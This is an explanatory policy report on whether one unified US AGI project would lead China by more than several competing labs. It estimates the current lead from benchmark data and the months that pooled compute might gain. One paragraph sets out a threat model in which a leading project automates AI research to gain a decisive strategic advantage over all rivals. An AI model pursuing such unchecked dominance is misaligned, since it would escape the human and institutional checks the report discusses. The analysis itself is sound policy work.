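# Would one unified US AGI project lead China by more than several competing ones, and would the difference matter for who holds power?

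## The question and its terms

Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are building AI systems at the frontier, in competition with one another and with developers in China. Since 2024, some American writers and officials have proposed a single national effort instead. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. One of their reasons is that a project with all the companies' computers and researchers should get further ahead of China than any one company could.

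Critics doubt that merging the American projects would increase the US lead over China. A merger pools resources, but it takes time to carry out and ends the competition that pushes American companies to work fast. It may also provoke China to speed up, obstruct the American effort or try harder to steal from it. In principle, all of these effects can be expressed as months of lead gained or lost, and the dispute is then about the total. If a merger did add months, there is still the question of whether they would change who ends up holding power, either between the two countries or inside the United States.

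### The terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The definition affects the comparison because a stricter standard would take longer to reach, giving a merged project more time to make up for a slow start. "Superintelligence" usually means AI much smarter than any human, though President Trump now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.

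A *project* is an organisation that trains its own frontier models with its own staff, computing power and leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate projects, while a firm that builds products on another company's model doesn't count as one. *Compute* is computing power for AI, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single Nvidia H100 chip. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training a model produces its *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without paying to train it, so theft can wipe out a lead that took years to build.

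*Lead time* (L) is the number of months between when the first US project reaches a given capability and when the first Chinese project does. The *domestic gap* is the number of months between the first and second US projects to reach it.

### Where the proposal came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates to 4 June 2024. In the essay's chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He calls this more a forecast than a recommendation, though he also thinks it is the only sane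 option.

His case about China rests on scale and security. A single project could bring the best scientists together and use every available GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models. He also thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, in which case China would steal them and eliminate any US lead. Only the scale argument strictly requires a merger, because a government could in principle guard three companies as well as one.

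In its November 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first of its ten key recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The Commission asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", the Defense Department's label for orders that suppliers must fill ahead of others. Despite the program's name, both measures involve multiple companies and neither requires them to merge.

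*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, departs further from the single-project idea. It calls for several parallel Manhattan-style "moonshots", on the grounds that AGI does not depend on hardware alone and the country can afford more than one attempt. It lists nationalisation as an issue for the government to clarify. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by contrast, argues mainly from security, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. A writer who invokes the Manhattan Project may therefore want one project or several.

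Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024) finds it unclear whether a merger would help or hurt the United States in the race with China. Pooled compute would speed the United States up, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and so might Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan. China might also centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently. The weights would be harder to steal, but the motive to steal them would grow. Hadshar and Davidson, who label the paper a rough research note, tentatively guess that a merger would not much improve the American chance of reaching AGI first and would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power. They don't estimate any of these effects in months, so the paper does little to settle the central disagreement.

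Other critics reject the framing. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national security race helps bring that race about. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central management of the technology as such, and Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) objects to using nuclear analogies to guide AI policy. None of these objections settles whether a merged project would be faster.

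### Four meanings of "centralising"

People who argue about centralising American AI often have different arrangements in mind.

| Arrangement | Who commands | Staff | Compute | Independent US frontier projects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | A federal body | Pooled | Pooled | One |
| Merger of companies | One company or joint venture | Pooled | Pooled | One |
| Pooled compute | Each company | Separate | Shared | Several |
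| One regulator | Each company, within common rules | Separate | Separate | Several |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project in which the government takes direct control of AGI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" in which the government also tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, mostly expects companies to merge. He compares the relationship to the one between the Pentagon and Boeing, and imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud providers and government in which researchers would not need to become government employees.

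Pooled compute without a merger has fewer advocates. Forethought suggests the closest option, a hybrid in which a central project would do only the first large stage of training and the safety testing. The project would have to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The same note gives an example of the regulator, a central body that would have to approve any company's plan to train a significantly more capable model before training began.

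In this report, "unified project" means one command with pooled staff and compute, and the calculations below assume this. A federal agency or a joint venture could run it. Which one does may matter a great deal for who holds power, but it makes little difference to the length of the US lead over China, except through how well the project is managed. Pooling compute alone would bring part of the gain with less disruption, and a regulator alone would bring no gain from scale.

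### US policy in late 2026

The companies are still separate and are close in capability. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of overall capability and three points behind it on another. Google had also released new models. Such indices cover only released models, so they can miss a gap between systems that the companies keep in-house.

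Two federal moves in the autumn did not change this arrangement. In late September technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, as Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force that will coordinate federal efforts and not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, although its name suggests something like Aschenbrenner's Project. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies among the groups the task force will consult, along with consumers and religious organisations. Clayton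 has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, so the report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

The US government has shown more interest in owning stakes in companies than in merging them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump spoke warmly in June 2026 of a government "partnership" with the AI firms. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* recounts a July report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government a 5% stake and had suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. By the start of December, the administration held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*,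 and was reportedly considering one in Nvidia. Such stakes do not merge the companies, since the government could own a tenth of every AI lab while each kept training its own models on its own machines. But they would give the government a voice in every lab's boardroom, which might make a later merger easier to arrange.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The incoming majority's plans listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern investigations, possible AI committees and chip exports. Some members want much more drastic action to halt AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Others publicly advocate outright nationalisation, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*,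 a column of 30 October. But nationalisation was not government policy, and as of early December neither the White House nor the incoming congressional leaders had announced any step towards merging the AI projects.

### Whether a merger is coming anyway

If the companies were certain to merge eventually, comparing one project with several would be pointless, and only the timing would matter. Aschenbrenner thinks some government project is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, and in an appendix they answer the three arguments for inevitability that they have heard.

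The argument from economies of scale is that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought replies that this depends on the ratio of revenue to cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that training AGI costs $100 billion and that AGI then earns $250 billion in total. Two companies that split the revenue evenly would each take in $125 billion and make a profit, while three would each take in about $83 billion and lose money. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of projects, but they reduce it to one only if total revenue falls below twice the cost of a single project. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending.

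Antitrust law is also an obstacle to monopoly. It is a real obstacle for companies that want to merge on their own initiative, but a weaker one when the government wants the merger, since Congress can write an exemption.

Another argument is that the leading project will automate AI research, improve faster than anyone else can match and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. That would leave only one project, even without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think rules could prevent it. They suggest, for example, requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, which would limit its lead. Such rules work only if the government imposes them while it can still make the leader comply.

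The remaining argument is that the state, for reasons of national security, will not leave such an important technology in private hands. Heavy government involvement seems likely, but it can take the form of defence contracts or public-private partnerships. The policy of late 2026, with its equity stakes and voluntary accord, fits that pattern better than it fits a merger. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so events have not refuted him. The government could still decide either way, so the effects of a merger are worth estimating.

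### Two leads, and a sum

"The lead" can mean either the US lead over China, which is L, or the leading project's lead over the next independent project, American or not. A merger can greatly change the second without changing the first.

In an invented example, the best American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company. The two American companies merge, and the merger makes them no faster. The United States is still eight months ahead of China, but the leading project's nearest competitor is now eight months behind it instead of one. Someone who hears that the merger "raised the lead from one month to eight" could easily conclude that America had gained seven months on China, when it had gained none. L, the lead over China, matters for the contest between the countries, while the leading project's distance from its nearest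 competitor, American or Chinese, affects how much one organisation can do before anyone else can match or check it.

For L, the effect of a merger comes down to a short sum, with every term in months:

**new lead = present lead + gain from pooling − cost of merging − rival's gain**

The gain from pooling is how much sooner the unified project reaches AGI because it has more compute and staff. The delay from merging is the time lost to reorganisation and, afterwards, to bureaucracy and the lack of competition. The rival's gain is how much sooner China reaches AGI because the United States merged its projects, whether through a Chinese merger or through theft, plus any delay that Chinese obstruction causes the American project. The rival's gain could be negative if the unified project guarded its model weights so much better that China lost more from failed theft than it gained from extra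 effort. The merger widens the lead only if the gain from pooling exceeds the other two combined. Nobody has observed any of the three yet, because the companies have not merged. Only the present lead can be measured now.

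## How far ahead of China the competing US projects are now

Analysts measure the present lead by picking a level of capability and counting the months between the first American model to reach it and the first Chinese one. Averaging these gaps over many levels gives an estimate of the lead, L. Estimates for 2026 mostly run from a little over three months to about eight. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

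### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure a model's capability by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table below applies the method to four scores that Epoch published in May 2026.

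| Score | First US model to reach it | First Chinese model to reach it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 months |

The delays vary this much because companies improve in jumps. OpenAI's o3 passed scores of 145 and 147 on the same day, while Chinese companies took six months to get from 145 to 147. The four delays average 6.5 months, but four other scores would give a different average.

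Epoch avoids this problem by measuring the lag every day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the lag was five months. If no better Chinese model followed, the lag would grow by a day every day and exceed six months by the end of May. Averaging over all days therefore gives a longer lag than averaging over release days alone.

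By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and December 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point error in one model's score shifts its estimated lag by about two and a half months.

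### The estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's US-China data stop in December 2025, so the later figures come from related comparisons. One is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for the US-China gap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch's latest estimate of this lag on the Capabilities Index covers January to May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page adds an estimate for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit security flaws.

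Governments also run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the low end of the estimates, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks.

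| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, public index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months, from release dates |
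| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's two figures, seven months and then four, are weak evidence that China has been catching up, because the second rests on a more generous rule. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was eight points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about seven points, so the open-model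 lag has grown slightly, if it has changed at all.

CAISI's figure of eight months depends on which benchmarks it used. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It assumed that a model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the ability of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

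CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's testing also cast doubt on Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2. The company placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These results are a good reason to trust the claims of a two- or three-month lead less than the other estimates.

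Estimates of the lag in cyber ability differ with task length. On 70 short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as American models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Its overall estimate of 4 to 7 months is still lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had used outside data to put the lag of open models at 4 to 8 months.

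The cyber lag may have widened again since July. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, but this is only weak evidence because the two organisations use different tests.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead has gone

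The Beijing company Moonshot announced its AI model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It also cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held.

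The coding result is real but narrow. The ranking reflects which outputs people prefer, and Kimi K3 led it with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The same article reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and describes it as far behind there. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

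Government testers found a large gap in cyber skills between Kimi K3 and the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20. The testers didn't convert these results into a lag in months. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

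A Chinese model that matches US models at web design but is half a year behind at mathematics or long cyber tasks is still about half a year behind in the race to AGI, because it has to reach the standard for AGI in its weak areas too.

### Which way the errors run

All these estimates use release dates, but L concerns the dates on which projects first have a capability. If American companies hold a finished model for *a* months before releasing it, and Chinese companies hold theirs for *c* months, then:

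**true lead = measured lag + a − c**

As a made-up example, suppose American companies wait three months before releasing a new model and Chinese companies wait one. If the measured lag were six months, the true lead would be eight. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the measured lag would overstate the lead. Epoch says its open-model figure may be too low because leading closed labs don't always release their best models, for reasons that include safety and competition. Outsiders don't know how long either country's companies wait.

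Benchmarks that models have nearly solved, and indexes that weight them heavily, usually make China's lag look too short. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, slightly above Opus 4.6. Even a much better model could hardly have scored higher. On a set of abstract puzzles that was still hard for every model, V4 Pro solved 46%, Opus 4.6 solved 63% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%.

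Tuning for public tests has the same effect. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Z.ai fit that explanation.

It is harder to tell whether distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, makes the measured lag misleading. Zvi thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's weak cyber results. A distilled model may imitate common skills well but lack less common ones, in which case its benchmark scores make the lag look too short. But if imitation does produce the capability, the short lag is real, since a Chinese project that reaches AGI by copying has still reached it. The measured lag would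 then be accurate as long as copying remained possible, but it would be weak evidence of how fast China could advance without American models to learn from.

A smaller error in the opposite direction overstates China's lag. UK AISI did not tune its setup to each open model and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. Testers who know American models better could underestimate Chinese ones in this way, though CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing some of the developers' own results.

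On balance, the errors probably make the published estimates of China's lag too low, mainly because of public benchmarks and unreleased models. Nobody has measured by how much, so any precise correction would be a guess.

### The gap between American companies

By Epoch's count, the top place on the Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If one US company sets a record and another overtakes it seven weeks later, the domestic gap was at most seven weeks, and possibly less, because the second company could have matched the record before beating it.

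By Epoch's scores, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI overtook it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google regained the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro but lost it two weeks later to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which kept it for longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, from April, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, both scored about 1.5 points lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap of a little over a month of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic took eleven weeks to pass Gemini 3 Pro's November score.

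Many of the 17 changes in rank are too small to mean much, and some may be noise. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, for example, while the uncertainty on each score is several points. The count also leaves out unreleased models, so a company could be several months ahead internally even if the public ranking changed every few weeks.

Direct tests also suggest that the leading US projects are at roughly the same level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and neither was better at everything in CAISI's results. Mythos Preview led 57% to 41% at building software exploits, GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles, and they were two points apart on PortBench.

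### Two working values

The calculations in later sections provisionally assume a US lead of **7 months** and a domestic gap of **2 months**. Seven months is Epoch's long-run average and lies between CAISI's two overall results for 2026. Four months would be defensible if the public benchmarks are reliable, and ten if American companies are holding back much better models. Two months is somewhat longer than the typical stay at the top of the index, to allow for unreleased models.

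Together, the two values imply that the second American project would reach AGI five months before the first Chinese one. If the leading American company fell behind the second, the US lead would shrink by two months, to five.

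## How much time pooled computing power would gain

If the five largest American AI developers merged, the unified project would have about three and a half times the computing power of the biggest of them. That would probably bring AGI four to eight months sooner, before subtracting any time lost to the disruption of merging. The estimate of computing power comes from reasonably good data, but converting it into months requires assumptions, above all about how strongly the speed of research depends on compute, which nobody has measured well.

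### How much compute each company uses

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) made rough estimates in May for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) refined them in September. The figures cover research, training and *inference* (running finished models, mostly for customers) on both rented and owned chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds estimates for the end of 2024.

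| Developer (millions of H100-equivalents) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | |
| Total divided by the largest | 3.5 | 3.5 | |

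The bottom row gives the *pooling factor*, m, which is the unified project's compute divided by that of the largest single project before the merger. It was 3.5 in both years, although total compute quadrupled and OpenAI overtook DeepMind.

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch calculated how many chips that would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives almost the same number, 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, and if it also had only 42% as much compute, m would be about 3.3.

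Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, because both companies run advertising and recommendation systems and Google rents chips out. Epoch guesses that DeepMind used a little under half of Google's working chips and that Meta's lab used about half of Meta's. If DeepMind's use were at the top of its estimated range, DeepMind would be the largest project and m would fall to 2.8.

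Which companies merge matters as much as these uncertainties. If only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic merged, m would be 2.6. It also matters who is ahead at the time, since the project with the best models may not have the most chips. If Anthropic were in the lead, pooling would multiply its compute by about five.

All of these companies have grown since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic should have more than 3.5 gigawatts this year and aims to double that in 2027.

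Some of Anthropic's growth in computing power comes from a competitor. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity on 30 September, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, but it rents a large part of that to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October. Such deals move computing power from one developer to another without changing the total.

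Epoch has not published a full set of figures for the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute during the year while the other three triple theirs, the pooling factor would be about 3.1. The calculations below use 3.5, which is based on actual estimates but may already be slightly high.

### What a merger could not pool

Much of this compute serves customers. Epoch estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. If every company did the same and the unified project kept all their products running, it would have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute. If it closed the products and used every chip for research, it would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, but the government would have to replace the revenue that pays for the chips. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent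 $5.6 billion on compute, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

Contracts are more likely to delay pooling than to reduce the amount of compute pooled. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a unified project formed by merging AI labs would still rent from outside companies. Muppidi and Huang count $895.4 billion of commitments through 2045 that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. A unified project would inherit those bills along with the capacity. Some of the capacity is less secure, because either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in January and March 2027.

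The companies also use different chips. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia's, DeepMind mostly uses Google's own TPUs, and about half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The fleets can be added together this way, but a single training run wouldn't necessarily be able to use them all. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, so one company can use a mixed fleet, though giving separate jobs to different chips is easier than training one model on all of them.

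Data centres far apart could train one model together with little delay. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run spread over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each site processes its share of a batch of data, and the sites then combine their results before starting the next batch. Epoch designed the network so that this exchange would lengthen training by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But the example uses the same type of Nvidia server at every site, and a merged project would have to build the network before it could train this way.

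These limits apply mostly to very large training runs. Research also includes many smaller experiments, which can run in different places on different chips. Epoch estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A merged project could therefore use most of the pool fairly soon, though probably not all of it.

### Pooling as a head start

The simplest way to turn m into months is to ask how long the leading project would have taken to reach the same compute by itself. If its compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows m-fold in ln(m)/ln(G) years, so:

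**months gained = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G)**

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With G = 4 and m = 3.5, the formula gives about 11 months. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year.

But capability also rises because algorithms improve, and a merger would not multiply that improvement by 3.5. If better algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year, an assumed round number, effective compute grows twelvefold a year (4 × 3). A one-off gain of 3.5 times is then worth only about six months.

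The gain would be six months if algorithmic progress stayed on its old schedule, and 11 months if the extra compute also brought that progress forward by 11 months. The latter could eventually happen if compute alone drove algorithmic progress. But researchers matter too, and the effect would take time to build up, so six months is the safer estimate.

A merger would also combine the companies' algorithmic secrets. The formula leaves out this gain, which is probably small. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks such secrets leak constantly as companies study each other's models and hire each other's researchers.

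| Case | m | Months gained, compute only (G = 4) | Months gained, effective compute (G = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic merge | 2.6 | 8 | 5 |
| All five merge, a fifth of the pool unusable | 2.8 | 9 | 5 |
| All five merge, illustration for end of 2026 | 3.1 | 10 | 5 |
| All five merge, end-2025 estimates | 3.5 | 11 | 6 |
| All five merge, Anthropic in the lead | 5.1 | 14 | 8 |
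| All five merge and close their products | 7.0 | 17 | 9 |

The time gained varies much less than the compute because it depends on the logarithm of compute. If compute grows twelvefold a year, each doubling gains a little over three months, so even a large error in Epoch's estimates would change the answer by only a month or two.

### A check against the gap with China

The US lead over China provides a rough test of how much time extra compute gains. If the leading American project has ten times the compute of the leading Chinese one, and this accounts for the whole seven-month lead, then a factor of 3.5 would gain about four months, because it is a little over half of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.

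The tenfold ratio is an assumption. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI at 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese company DeepSeek at barely 1%, which suggests a ratio of five to ten. A fivefold ratio would raise the estimated gain to between five and six months.

Four months is probably too low an estimate of the time a frontier project would gain from pooled compute. Having a tenth of the compute sets a Chinese company back only seven months, because it can make up for much of the shortfall by reading American papers, distilling American models and skipping approaches that American companies have already found to fail. A leader has nobody to copy and must use its own compute to find each improvement, so extra compute should gain it more time than the US-China gap implies. The section on the Chinese response covers how much of that gain China could then copy.

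### Pooling as faster research

The head-start formula treats extra compute as one larger step and leaves the pace of research unchanged. Yet a project that can run more experiments at once may also find improvements faster. One can represent this with a speed factor, s, the number of times faster the unified project advances once it is working:

**s = m^a**

The exponent a describes how strongly research speed depends on compute. A project with 3.5 times the compute would work 3.5 times as fast if a were 1, and no faster if a were 0. With a = 0.18 it would work about 1.25 times as fast, and with a = 0.32 about 1.5 times as fast.

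The time saved then depends on how far away AGI is. If D is the number of months the leading project would still need without a merger:

**months gained = D × (1 − 1/s)**

If AGI is two years away, a speed factor of 1.25 saves about 5 months and a factor of 1.5 saves 8. If AGI is one year away, the savings are half as large. A merger therefore gains more time in a long race than in a short one, whereas the head-start formula gives the same result for both.

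The rate formula becomes less reliable as D grows. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, that use "semi-endogenous" growth for software. In such models, each improvement usually takes more research than the one before, so the extra speed from a one-off increase in compute fades over time, and the project ends up with a fixed head start.

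Adding the results of the two formulas would count the same chips twice, because a chip running an experiment cannot train the final model at the same time. A real project would split the pooled compute between the two uses and get part of each gain.

### Does compute limit the speed of research?

None of the published work considered here gives a value of *a* that fits a merger, so 0.18 and 0.32 are assumptions. Several studies offer evidence on whether they are too high or too low.

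The AI Futures Project imagines a company that gets a thousand times as many researchers, all the new ones as good as the best humans, but no more compute. In its model, progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers lack the compute to test all their ideas. If research speed were proportional to the number of researchers raised to a fixed power, that exponent would be about 0.47. If doubling both researchers and compute also doubled the speed, the exponent on compute would be 0.53, and pooling compute would make research almost twice as fast. Work that would have taken two years would then take about one. The group adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and takes this as a sign that compute matters more.

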